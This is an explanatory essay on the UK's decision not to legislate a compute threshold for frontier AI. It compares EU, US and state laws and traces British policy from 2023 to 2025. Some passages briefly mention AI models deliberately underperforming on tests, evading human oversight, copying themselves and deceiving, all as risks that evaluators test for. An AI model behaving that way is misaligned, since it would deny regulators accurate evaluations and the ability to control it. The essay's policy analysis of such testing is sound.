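# The United Kingdom's choice not to legislate a compute threshold for frontier AI

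## What a compute threshold is and which laws use one

A model's training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train it. A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which legal duties apply to the model or its developer. The European Union and California have compute thresholds in force, and New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027. The United Kingdom has no compute threshold. It also has no law on frontier AI, the British government's term since 2023 for highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones of the day. A country can have one without the other. A frontier AI law can use a different test to decide whom it covers, and the United States had a compute threshold in an executive order for about fifteen months without any frontier AI statute.

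### Counting the operations

The usual unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, which means a single addition or multiplication of the kind computers do with decimal numbers. It is a total and not a speed, though even policy papers sometimes gloss it as operations "per second". For large language models a rule of thumb gives a fair estimate before training starts:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

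Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the word fragments it learns from. The 6 is the number of operations per parameter per token, roughly two to make a prediction and roughly four to work out how the parameter should change.

The largest version of Llama 3.1, which Meta released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters and learned from 15.6 trillion tokens. So its training compute was about

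6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

That is almost four times the EU threshold of 10^25 and well under half the American threshold of 10^26. The model is old and is only an example.

The other way to calculate training compute is from the hardware. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, the fullest defence of such thresholds, give the example of an NVIDIA A100 chip, which performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at full speed. At that rate, a run of 10^25 operations would need some 53,000 chips for a week, and more in practice because chips don't run at full speed. They estimate that renting the chips for such a run would cost about $7 million in 2024 prices, and $70 million for a run of 10^26. Companies plan spending on that scale carefully, so they know roughly how much compute a run will use before it begins.

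### What crossing the line means

A regulator can't examine every model, and it would like to know which ones to examine before they are finished. Heim and Koessler propose using compute as an "initial filter". A developer whose model exceeds the threshold must notify the authorities, test the model or open it to examination, and the test results should then determine which safety measures it needs. They compare this with the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires online platforms with 45 million monthly users in the Union to assess the systemic risks they pose, although reaching that number does not in itself make a platform dangerous.

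A compute threshold is based on the amount of computation used to train a model. A capability threshold is based on what the model can do, such as giving real help to someone trying to make a biological weapon. A risk threshold sets how likely a given level of harm is allowed to be. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) cite risk thresholds from older industries, including American aviation, which allows a one-in-a-billion chance per flight-hour of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing. They would in principle like AI companies to decide by risk too, but estimates of AI risk are still so unreliable that they recommend using them only to help choose capability thresholds, and then deciding mainly by capability.

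The main problem with using capability instead of compute as a legal threshold is timing. A capability test requires a trained model, and by then somebody may have stolen it. Heim and Koessler add that testers struggle to prove that a model lacks an ability, that small changes in the wording of a question can change the result, and that a company can choose flattering tests or have its model underperform on purpose. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) point out that developers have a reason not to look for dangerous properties if finding one brings them under the law. These difficulties matter for Britain because it defines frontier AI by capability, although its government proposed a threshold based partly on compute in February 2024.

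### The laws as they stand

The American figure of 10^26 comes from Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023. Companies training a model above that threshold had to notify the federal government, describe how they protected the model's weights (its learned parameters) from theft, and share their safety test results. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10^23. As of July 2024, no company had officially reported a model above the general threshold. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025 (Caputo, 2025, *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*), but state law continued to use the 10^26 figure.

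The EU's AI Act sets its threshold ten times lower and attaches more duties to it. Under Article 51(2), as reproduced on ai-act-law.eu, the law presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The Act defines those as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, which is very nearly the British definition of frontier AI, but the EU added a compute figure. A provider whose model exceeds the threshold must notify the European Commission within two weeks, evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The presumption is rebuttable, so a provider can argue that its model poses no systemic risk, and the Commission can also designate a model below the threshold.

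Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties by evaluating models, restricting their access to the market and fining providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026) in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. Article 51 remains the rule for classifying models with systemic risk, according to the Commission's *Article 51* page, which gives the text consolidated to 27 July 2026.

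California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026 and was the first state law to require standardised safety disclosures from frontier developers, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Its text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), sets out two tiers of duties. Anyone who trains, or starts to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations is a "frontier developer". They must publish a transparency report when they release a new frontier model, and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life. Frontier developers whose revenue, together with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year must also write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, summarise their risk assessments publicly, and send the state regular summaries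 of the risks from models they use internally. Some accounts wrongly describe the whole law as applying only above $500 million.

New York has copied this design. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version on 27 March 2026, according to the legal alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The original covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million of compute. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the final version adopts California's two tiers, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* confirms that developers now count as large based on their revenue. Both states' laws are at risk because the White House has been urging Congress to override state AI laws.

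The federal government has meanwhile gone back to having a threshold of its own, but of a different sort. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order of 2 June 2026, tells agencies to build a classified set of tests for a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency then decides which models are "covered frontier models". Compute plays no stated part. Developers may give the government access to such models for up to 30 days before they release them to other trusted partners, and the order disclaims any power to require a licence. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank, objects that the order defines access by criteria that nobody outside can see, whereas the EU's powers rest on published law. Secrecy may be reasonable for tests of cyberattack skills. It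 does mean that a developer cannot work out for itself whether its model is covered, which is the one thing a compute threshold does well. (Ten days later Washington also restricted foreign access to two Anthropic models, by a separate export directive.)

*Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS that runs to June 2026, cites estimates by the research group Epoch AI that three models exceed the 10^26 threshold and around fifteen more fall between 10^25 and 10^26. The true numbers are probably higher because companies rarely publish how much compute they use. CSIS also finds that these laws place largely similar duties on developers, centred on a published safety framework and risk assessment, but differ in which models and risks they cover.

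### The argument over compute

The arguments for a compute threshold are mostly practical. Heim and Koessler argue that compute is easy to calculate and that cloud providers can check it without seeing a developer's secrets. A threshold is also hard to evade, because a developer that uses less compute with the same algorithms gets a weaker model. And because compute rises with spending, a threshold keeps start-ups and universities out of scope. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, reckoned that only a few companies could carry out frontier training runs, once or twice a year each, and that compliance would cost them a small fraction of what they spent on development. His proposals assume that more compute will continue to produce better models, and he wrote that they would be much less motivating if it did not.

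Critics first object that compute is only weakly linked to danger. Heim and Koessler concede that compute correlates imperfectly with a model's prediction error, prediction error with capability, and capability with risk. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that no machine-learning research identifies 10^26 as the point where catastrophe becomes likely, and that the figure was a rough way to cover the generation of models after GPT-4. But they also accept that laws often use proxies. The objection is strongest where crossing the threshold has large legal consequences, and under present laws the consequences are fairly small. California mainly requires disclosure, the EU lets providers contest the presumption, and neither forbids a model because of its size.

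Algorithms also improve, letting developers reach the same ability with less compute, so a fixed threshold gradually stops covering models that it would once have covered. Regulators can lower the threshold, and Heim and Koessler expect this change to be slow enough for regulators to keep up. But the same progress, along with cheaper chips, puts any given level within reach of more small developers, which is a reason to raise the threshold. Heim and Koessler acknowledge that it is not obvious whether to raise or lower it.

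The objection that has held up best concerns compute spent after the main training run. In mid-2024 Heim and Koessler recommended counting only that run, known as pretraining, because later fine-tuning usually added about 1%. That September OpenAI released o1, a model trained through reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) to reason before answering, which did better the longer it reasoned. The smaller o1-mini beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, and Ball and Ramakrishnan think its training compute almost certainly fell below 10^26 operations. By mid-2025 they were citing estimates that post-training took 10 to 20% of a model's training compute, with many observers expecting that share to rise. Caputo doubts that the EU's wording on cumulative compute is broad enough to cover the sources of the new capabilities.

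Careful drafting solves part of this problem. SB 53 counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards its threshold of 10^26 operations, and a recital of the AI Act counts fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data. Neither counts the compute a model uses to answer users. The best defence of this omission is that the companies with the strongest reasoning models also have the biggest training runs, so their flagship models will cross the threshold anyway. Ball and Ramakrishnan themselves expect this of the most powerful models. Small but capable models can still fall below the threshold, even when a hundred of them work together. The EU can designate such a model individually. California has no equivalent power, although Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 53's stricter predecessor in 2024 partly because smaller models might prove just as dangerous.

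Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether a failed run that restarts from a saved copy should count twice, and how to count compute for a model that keeps learning after release or was designed by another AI. They worry that states will answer differently and that firms will adjust their counting to stay just below the threshold. Heim and Koessler reply that the compute of leading models has been growing about fourfold a year, so these details hardly matter. The Llama example partly supports this, since its count would have to omit almost three-quarters of its operations to fall below the EU's threshold, but the details would matter a lot for a model at 1.1 × 10^25.

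Almost every reply above relies on somebody revising the threshold, and the record so far is not encouraging. Article 51(3) of the EU AI Act requires the Commission to amend the threshold when technology makes that necessary. A review was among the Commission's priorities for 2026, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). But Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that in April the Commission had not committed to a change, although experts and EU governments had urged one and tens of models were likely to pass the threshold within months. Heim and Koessler had wanted regulators to look at the figure every couple of months. California's Department of Technology must review its definitions every year from 2027, but it can only recommend changes to the legislature. A threshold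 could instead move automatically, for instance by staying a factor of ten below the largest known training run, but none of these laws includes such a mechanism.

### Regulating the firm instead

Someone can accept all these objections and still want a frontier AI law, as Ball and Ramakrishnan do. They would use features of the company, not its models, to decide who is covered, and their sample wording applies to any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on research and development of advanced general-purpose AI. They think AI developers are more like banks than drug makers. Regulators approve drugs one at a time because a drug stays the same once it leaves the factory, whereas a bank's products change constantly and their safety depends on the bank's conduct. A law aimed at the firm can deal with a stolen algorithm, a saboteur on the staff or a risky model that the company uses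 only internally, and nobody has to decide when an updated model counts as a new one. Spending also changes more slowly than technology, so legislators would have to revisit the threshold less often.

A developer could try to avoid such a law by splitting its spending among several subsidiaries. Company, labour and banking law already have ways of treating commonly controlled firms as one, and there are so few frontier developers that the split would be easy to spot. It would be harder to deal with dangerous abilities spreading to cheap models from small firms. Ball and Ramakrishnan say they have no very good answer to that, only that the largest developers would still need watching. A compute threshold would miss many of the same models. The two approaches can also be combined, as in California, where the law uses compute to define a frontier developer and revenue to set how much that developer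 has to do.

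## 2023 to mid-2024: a definition by capability, a testing institute and a proposed threshold

In March 2023 Rishi Sunak's Conservative government published *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, a white paper (a formal statement of policy, often a step towards a bill) that set out a plan to regulate AI by how people use it. Existing regulators would apply five principles within their own sectors: safety, security and robustness; transparency and explainability; fairness; accountability and governance; and contestability and redress. The principles had no legal force, and there would be no new AI regulator. Ministers expected to give regulators a duty to have regard to the principles later, but said they would drop the idea if the system worked without one. Michelle Donelan, the science and technology secretary, argued in the foreword that a chatbot summarising an article poses very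 different risks from the same chatbot giving medical advice, and that legislating too early could burden businesses.

This plan fits poorly with foundation models, which learn from vast quantities of data and which other companies can then adapt to many tasks. The government conceded that no single regulator's remit was likely to cover large language models, but still thought it was too early for specific regulation. However, it suggested in a case study that the compute used to train them could be monitored, because governments can measure and control compute far more easily than data or skilled staff. One option was a legal duty to report models "over a certain size". It added that the measure might become less useful if development became more open-source, and it asked the public whether measuring compute could help to govern foundation models. The passage gives no figure, but it describes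 the basic idea of a compute threshold seven months before President Biden's executive order put one into effect.

### A definition that moves

By the autumn the government was paying more attention to the most powerful models. For the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023, it defined frontier AI as versatile, highly capable models whose abilities match or exceed those of "today's most advanced models". It repeated this wording in *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2024), its response to the consultation on the white paper of the same title.

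The definition compares a model with "today's" models. A developer that starts a training run in January and finishes in June can't know in January whether its model will match those its rivals have released by June. Even in June, it would have to decide which tasks to compare, because the definition names none. With a compute threshold, it could calculate before training began whether the model would cross it.

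A moving definition is useful because nobody has to keep revising it. But a model that could help someone build a weapon would no longer count as frontier AI once better models appeared, even though it would still have that ability. Neither point mattered much for a summit, where the definition only had to identify the meeting's subject, but a law would have needed a more precise definition.

### Testing by agreement

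In *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, Rishi Sunak (2023) told the Royal Society a week before the summit that Britain's answer was "not to rush to regulate". His reasons were that the government had a presumption in favour of innovation and could not write sensible laws for something "we don't yet fully understand". He also said that only the companies developing AI were testing its safety, and that the country should not rely on them "marking their own homework". He wanted the government to test models itself. It had already put £100 million into a taskforce, and he announced an AI Safety Institute. He said AI companies had given Britain, and no other country, privileged access to their models.

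The argument that the government knows too little to legislate is a good one against detailed rules on how to build a model. It is much weaker against a duty to report, such as the one the American order imposed that same month, because a government that knows too little has more reason to require information. The argument should also weaken as the government learns more, whereas a presumption in favour of innovation could last indefinitely.

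At Bletchley, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the EU agreed on a declaration. In the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), they recognised that frontier models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They extended the British definition to narrow models with comparable and potentially harmful capabilities, which might arise in a single field such as biology. They resolved to build risk-based policies but accepted that national approaches might differ. They set no numerical threshold and left each country free to adopt one.

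A smaller group met on the second day to discuss testing. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the chair's statement of what they agreed, lists ten countries, the EU and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. China was not included. The participants agreed that new models need rigorous assessment before and after deployment, especially for dangers to national security and public safety. The commitments were loose. Governments would "plan to" collaborate and would develop shared standards "in due course". They also accepted a growing role in seeing that outsiders evaluated models developed in their own countries, while governments elsewhere remained responsible for protecting citizens from models deployed on their territory. This division was awkward for Britain because most of the companies were American.

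The AI Safety Institute (AISI) opened the same day. It put the existing Frontier AI Taskforce on a permanent footing, according to the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*. Its mission, in the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), was to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI, and it had three functions:

1. It would evaluate advanced AI systems. Early tests would cover misuse (for example in cybercrime or weapons), harm to society, the strength of safeguards, and abilities that might let a system escape human control.
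2. It would carry out and support basic research on AI safety, including research on how to improve the tests.
3. It would set up channels for sharing information, on a voluntary basis, among governments, companies, researchers and the public.

The case for a state body was that companies' own tests followed no common standard, that outsiders couldn't verify the results, and that tests bearing on national security required very sensitive knowledge. But the UK government said AISI "is not a regulator and will not determine government regulation". It would not certify any system as safe or take responsibility for decisions to release one. If it found a dangerous capability, it would discuss safeguards with the developer and work with the government's existing risk and regulatory bodies.

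Four weeks later, Viscount Camrose, the AI minister, defended this arrangement to the House of Lords Communications and Digital Select Committee (*Corrected oral evidence*, 2023). He said he had no philosophical objection to legislation, but the knowledge to support a law on frontier AI did not yet exist anywhere. He had no timetable for legislation, though he suspected that binding requirements would inevitably come. The largest laboratories had agreed to hand over their safety plans and models for evaluation. No Chinese company had made such an agreement with Britain.

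The Bishop of Leeds asked what sanction a company would face if it declined to follow the government's safety suggestions. Camrose answered that the company might be breaking an existing rule and that, if not, its refusal would be evidence of a need to regulate "and move quickly". So where existing law did not apply, the sanction was the threat of a new law, which works only if companies believe that one could come quickly. Lizzie Greenhalgh, an official giving evidence beside him, defended voluntary agreements partly because legislation "can take a while". AISI could indeed start work at once, but the slowness of legislation also made the minister's threat less credible.

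### The February 2024 proposal

The government received 409 written responses to its white paper and replied in February 2024. It still wanted to regulate most AI by use but accepted that this left a gap. A flaw in one general-purpose model could cause harm across the economy, and existing rules often applied to the company using a model rather than the one that built it. The government gave the example of a fictional accountancy firm that buys a recruitment tool from a British company. The tool relies on a foreign foundation model trained on biased employment records, and a rejected applicant claims discrimination. It would be hard under equality law to hold anyone but the accountancy firm liable.

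Voluntary agreements were helping at the time, but the government doubted that they would always be enough. Companies were competing intensely to release more capable systems, and their commercial incentives might not match the public interest. If more firms began building such systems, voluntary arrangements would become much harder to manage. The government expected that every jurisdiction would eventually want some mandatory rules for the developers of these systems.

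To decide which developers to cover, the government proposed "dynamic thresholds" that could change quickly as AI advanced. The first ones could rely on forecasts of a model's capabilities based on two proxies, the compute used to train it and capability benchmarking. Benchmarking meant testing models in certain risk areas to find where high capability brings high risk. The government thought that together these proxies could predict capabilities "reasonably well", at least for the time being, although it might need a range of thresholds. It wanted to regulate by capability and the associated risk wherever possible. But some controls might have to apply before anyone knew what a model could do, and then "limited and careful use of proxies" might be necessary. Heim and Koessler made much the same argument for compute later that year.

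The proposal included no compute figure and did not settle who would move the thresholds or how often. It also did not settle how to combine the two proxies, which would have made a large difference. If a law covered any model exceeding *either* a compute threshold or a capability threshold, developers of the largest models would know in advance that they were covered, and testing could bring in a small but dangerous model. If a model had to exceed *both*, its developer might not know whether it was covered until after training, and a small model would not be covered however capable it was.

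Half of the respondents had thought compute an inadequate proxy, and many of them argued that rapid progress would soon make any threshold outdated. Nearly half somewhat agreed that measuring compute would be useful, for instance alongside other measures. The main summary mentions only the critics, and the supporters appear in an annex. The government acknowledged the criticism but kept compute in its proposal. One of its questions for further work was whether compute was "a useful proxy for now, if thresholds remain dynamic".

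In early 2024 the government was inclined to use compute as one of two tests in a law that it was not yet willing to introduce. Britain's lack of a compute threshold at that point therefore did not mean that the government had rejected compute as a test. The law might have required developers to be open about their training data, manage risks, meet standards of corporate governance and act against misuse or bias. The government also raised the possibility of pausing a model's development and restricting the open release of models with certain capabilities.

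### The conditions for a law

All countries would ultimately have to legislate, the UK government wrote, "once understanding of risk has matured". Acting too soon, even with narrow rules, might fail to address the risks, produce rules that quickly went out of date, or stifle innovation. Before legislating, it would have to reach five conclusions:

1. Existing measures to reduce the risks were no longer adequate.
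2. It had identified interventions that would reduce those risks in a targeted way.
3. It was not sufficiently confident that all relevant parties would carry out voluntary measures effectively.
4. Existing legal powers could not deal with the risks effectively.
5. Mandatory measures could reduce the risks significantly without unduly dampening innovation and competition.

The government had already come close to the conclusion about existing legal powers, writing elsewhere in the same response that existing law was unlikely to affect the developers of highly capable general-purpose systems in a way that sufficiently reduced risk. One important developer's refusal to cooperate could have been enough to meet the test for voluntary measures, because the government needed confidence in *all* relevant parties to rely on such measures. The government did not say whether the absent Chinese companies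 counted as relevant.

The other conditions made it much easier for ministers to delay. The government set no measurements or deadline for them, and no independent body would judge whether Britain had met them. Much of the evidence on whether existing measures were adequate would come from AISI, which depended on developers for access. The requirement to protect innovation was the hardest to satisfy in advance, because no country had much experience of regulating frontier models. A simple duty to report large training runs would have met that requirement more easily than a licensing system, but the government set the same conditions for all binding measures.

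The government committed to consulting experts in the summer of 2024 and publishing an update on new responsibilities for developers by the end of the year.

### Fitting in with other countries

British ministers had wanted from the start to make their rules compatible with other countries' rules. In its 2023 white paper, the UK government promised to support such interoperability to ease the burden on business and give Britain more influence over global standards. Camrose told the Lords that any country's AI rules had to be "highly interoperable" with those of others, though he acknowledged that Britain and the EU had "slightly different philosophies". As an example of success, he cited British-led guidelines for developing AI securely, which 23 agencies in 18 countries had endorsed.

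The UK government went further in its February 2024 response, writing that domestic and international approaches "must develop in tandem" and that Britain would both influence developments abroad and respond to them. It would seek "appropriate levels of coherence" with other regulatory systems and keep trade barriers low, using shared technical standards and methods for checking AI systems. Respondents had warned that divergent or overlapping rules would be costly to comply with.

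None of this was an argument against a compute threshold itself, because a developer that already counts its training compute for one government can give the same number to another. Choosing a figure was difficult in practice, since the American and EU figures differed and the EU's was not yet in force. But different thresholds do not by themselves create a conflict, because a model above both is covered by both. The costs that respondents feared come mostly from having to write different reports or run different tests once a model is covered. Coherence with foreign rules was therefore a reason to design British duties carefully, and perhaps to see what the EU did first, but it does not explain having no duties at all.

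### Thresholds that companies set themselves

At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to set their own risk thresholds under the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Others joined later. A UK government announcement listed OpenAI, xAI, Samsung and the Chinese developer Zhipu.ai among the first signatories. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before a summit in France in early 2025, explaining how it would measure the risks of its frontier models and when severe risks would become "intolerable" unless it reduced them. If it could not keep the risks below that level, it would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all". Companies would take advice on their thresholds from trusted parties, including their home governments "as appropriate".

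The next day, 27 countries and the EU agreed to develop shared thresholds for severe risks, such as a model giving meaningful help to someone making chemical or biological weapons, or evading human oversight, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. Donelan said that companies would set the levels of risk beyond which they wouldn't release their models, while countries would work together to decide where risks became severe. The countries planned to develop proposals and discuss them in France.

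A compute threshold in law determines which developers have legal duties, and it is the same for all of them. The thresholds in the Seoul commitments instead concern when a company should stop, and the law firm Freshfields noted in its summary that each company decides for itself which risks are intolerable. Two companies could therefore set different thresholds, and either could change its own later. A company that broke its promise would face criticism but no legal penalty under the commitments, which covered only the companies that signed them.

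As written, though, the Seoul pledge is stricter than the compute laws. A developer that crosses 10^25 or 10^26 operations has to report, test or publish but may continue training, whereas a company that reaches the level of risk it has defined as intolerable has promised to stop. The two approaches can be combined, as California's SB 53 later did by requiring developers above its thresholds to follow the safety frameworks they write.

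## July 2024 to summer 2026: the promised bill and its delays

Labour won the general election of 4 July 2024 after promising the frontier AI law that the Conservatives had put off. It first made the promise during the Bletchley summit, when Peter Kyle, its technology spokesman, called Rishi Sunak an "inaction man" for declining to rush into regulation. A Labour government would require companies to report before training models above a certain "capability threshold" and to carry out safety tests with independent oversight, according to LBC's *Labour vows to force firms developing powerful AI to meet requirements* (2023).

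Labour's 2024 manifesto made a vaguer promise of "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models" and dropped the mention of a threshold. The new government softened the promise again on 17 July in the King's Speech, which ministers write to set out their plans for legislation. It said it would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" to place requirements on the developers of the most powerful models. *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda, but no AI bill* (Jones, 2026) calls this commitment "somewhat more tentative" than the manifesto. The official text, *The King's Speech 2024* (2024), names planned bills in brackets after the promises they would carry out. It lists the Employment Rights Bill after the sentence on workers' rights but no bill after the next sentence, which covers AI.

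Euronews (2024) reported that many people had expected a bill. The law firm Osborne Clarke suggested that either the legislation was not ready or ministers wanted to consult further because they disagreed on the harder questions or lacked direction. Kyle, by then technology secretary, said the government would "shortly launch a consultation" on its proposals. The Liberal Democrat MP Sarah Olney was still waiting for the consultation more than a year later, when she wrote *The stakes are too high* (PoliticsHome, 2025).

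### What the bill was meant to do

The government never published the bill's text, so the public evidence about it consists of Kyle's remarks and press reports. Kyle told technology companies that it would not become a "Christmas tree bill", meaning one to which everybody adds their own provisions. According to the trade publication Computing, the bill would concern only the most advanced models, make companies' voluntary safety commitments legally binding, and turn AISI into an arm's-length body, which is publicly funded but works at some distance from ministers.

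Kyle confirmed this plan on the record at a *Financial Times* conference in November 2024. He said that the voluntary testing agreements were working but that leading developers needed some binding requirements, and that legislation would follow in 2025 (Tech Monitor). In December he told MPs that the law would not make the testing conditions any stricter (Hersey, 2024, *UK's AI safety code won't be stricter when made law*).

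The companies had agreed at Bletchley to testing and at Seoul to writing safety frameworks. According to most reports, the bill would have made testing binding by requiring companies to submit models to AISI. A court could enforce that duty fairly easily, because a company either hands over the model or doesn't. The Seoul commitments are harder to turn into law because each company sets its own limits. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* (2024), a position paper with contributors from universities, Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta, considered them a good starting point but warned against copying them into an Act.

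If the legal conditions were no stricter than the voluntary ones, a company that already cooperated would have lost little except the freedom to stop cooperating. The law would have made more difference to developers that had never agreed to testing, or that later changed their minds. It therefore seems less likely that the bill would have driven the leading companies away, though they could reasonably have worried that a later government would tighten the duties.

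Kyle's two aims left open who would punish a company that refused to comply. The Tony Blair Institute wanted AISI to stay out of enforcement, because developers cooperated with it as a trusted technical body. It suggested that ministers could impose penalties at first, using AISI's evidence, and that Britain might eventually need a new regulator. The Institute acknowledged that Britain could do little alone, since most development happened abroad, fines had limited effect on companies' behaviour, and Britain could not easily block a model's release worldwide. It still favoured enforcement powers, partly to signal that compliance mattered.

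### Which developers it would have covered

In early 2025, when he expected the bill within weeks, Caputo pointed out that a law on "the most powerful" models needs a statutory test for who has to comply. He thought the test might resemble the American and EU compute thresholds, or might be something new because compute was becoming a less reliable guide to what models could do.

The Tony Blair Institute called compute an "imperfect proxy" for risk. It saw similar problems with the $100 million training-cost threshold in the California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed later that month, since training could become cheaper and someone could build a small model specifically for a harmful purpose. It expected the answer to be a "dynamic composite" of measures, such as compute and training cost, updated over time. The Conservatives had proposed something similar in February 2024, but they paired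 compute with capability benchmarking. Their pairing was better because training cost depends largely on compute, so it gives a regulator little extra information about what a model can do.

The paper also argued that it was too early to put any threshold in an Act of Parliament. The Act would leave the threshold to departments, regulators and technical bodies. That would have made the threshold much easier to revise, and difficulty of revision is the weak point of the EU and Californian laws. But MPs would have voted without knowing how many developers the law would cover, and a later minister could have raised the threshold until it covered nobody. Britain could also have passed a frontier AI law and still had no compute threshold on the day it took effect. Kyle seems to have had a similar approach in mind, since he told MPs in December 2024 that any legislation would be broad to avoid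 "over-regulation".

The trigger also depends on when the duties begin. Labour's 2023 promise of reports before training would have required companies to forecast a model's abilities, probably from its compute. Under the later plan, companies would submit finished models, which removed that reason to use compute. But if a law requires testing only for highly capable models, there must be a way to identify those models before they are tested. Parliament could have solved this by setting a compute threshold, relying on developers' own tests, or having a minister name the companies.

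Naming companies in the bill would have fit the manifesto's phrase "handful of companies", and the existing agreements were with particular firms. A spending threshold like the one Ball and Ramakrishnan proposed in 2025 would also have fit the phrase. This is a guess from the manifesto's wording. No minister appears to have said publicly in these two years whether compute would determine which developers the bill covered, although a passing remark in a committee hearing would be easy to miss.

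Ministers spoke mostly about capability. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records that in January 2026 an MP asked whether the government had set a threshold of dangerous capability, for example in chemical or biological weapons, that would trigger action. The question suggests that ministers had not announced one. The following month a minister told the Lords that AISI tested models against "clear red lines", including a model's ability to copy itself and to deceive, according to Westminster Brief, which reproduces parliamentary debates. AISI ran these tests under voluntary agreements, so the red lines show what worried the government but not how a law would have chosen the models to test.

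### Waiting for Washington

The government did not introduce the bill in 2024. It was still officially committed to it in January 2025, when it agreed with the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that AI needed its own legislation and again promised to consult shortly, according to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* (2025).

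The government's priorities were changing, though. The same month, Prime Minister Keir Starmer released an AI Opportunities Action Plan that focused on innovation and made little mention of safety. In February he stayed away from the AI summit in Paris, where US Vice President JD Vance attacked "excessive regulation", and Britain and the United States declined to sign a pledge on "inclusive and sustainable" AI. That month the government also renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. *Fears Grow Over Delay of UK AI Safety Bill* (Jackson, 2025) reports that some people saw the new name as a move towards national interests and away from caution about risk. The renaming is weak evidence about the bill, because the institute kept testing models and, according to press reports, the bill would still give it that job.

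Later in February, anonymous Labour sources told the *Guardian* that the bill would not appear before the summer. Computing's *Government delays new AI Bill for six months* says ministers feared a backlash from the new Trump administration and wanted to align with it. The sources disagreed about how far work on the bill had got. A senior Labour figure said there were still "no hard proposals in terms of what the legislation looks like". Another source said a bill had been ready before Christmas, but ministers hesitated because it might make Britain less attractive to AI companies. Both could be partly right if officials had drafted something that ministers had not accepted. But if there were still no hard proposals, ministers' concerns about the Trump administration can't have been the only reason for the delay.

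Chi Onwurah, the Labour MP who chaired the committee, voiced her concern publicly in March. She had believed the bill was coming soon. Her committee had since raised the bill's absence with the science minister, Patrick Vallance, and asked whether it was a response to Vance's and Elon Musk's criticism of Europe's approach. Kyle's department told the *Guardian* that it still intended to legislate, was refining proposals that would "incentivise innovation and investment", and would consult "in due course".

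The official explanation was about investment, and the one about Donald Trump came from anonymous sources. The two are reasonably compatible, since much of the investment ministers wanted was American. But the evidence that a testing law would have put that investment at risk is weak. Jackson cites a Microsoft report which found that taking five years longer to roll out AI could cost Britain over £150 billion. That estimate concerns the use of AI across the whole economy, and requiring a few developers to submit models would come nowhere near causing such a delay unless they withheld their products from Britain. Computing also points out that British electricity prices, among the highest in the world, were already making data centres expensive, and a testing law would not have changed that.

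### A wider bill, then none

In June 2025 Kyle changed the plan to a broader bill that would cover copyright as well as safety and would have to wait for the next parliamentary session, Tech Monitor reported, citing the *Guardian*. Government sources expected that session to open around May 2026, which meant a delay of at least another year.

Copyright was one of the most contentious subjects Kyle could have added to the bill. Ministers were in a standoff with the House of Lords over a separate data bill and their plan to let AI companies train on copyrighted work unless the owner opted out. Elton John, Paul McCartney and Kate Bush opposed the plan. A government source said the AI bill could be the "vehicle" for a solution, and a bill that pleased musicians and publishers might have had more supporters in Parliament. But adding copyright would also make it the kind of Christmas tree bill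 that Kyle had promised to avoid, with other measures hung on it. A law on testing, which the leading companies had already accepted in practice, would now have to wait until the copyright dispute was settled.

Public opinion doesn't explain the delay. In a survey by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, 88% of respondents thought the government should be able to stop AI products that posed severe risks, and more than three-quarters wanted government or regulators, rather than private companies alone, to oversee safety.

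On 21 July 2025 a minister told the Lords that the consultation was still "in the process of being developed", according to Westminster Brief. Kyle had promised it a year earlier. Vallance said that summer that the government remained "committed to bringing forward AI legislation", and PoliticsHome quotes Kyle using the same sentence in July 2024. When Olney asked the department for a consultation date, it replied with a general statement about supporting regulators. The dated quotations support her case, though she was an opposition MP with a case to make.

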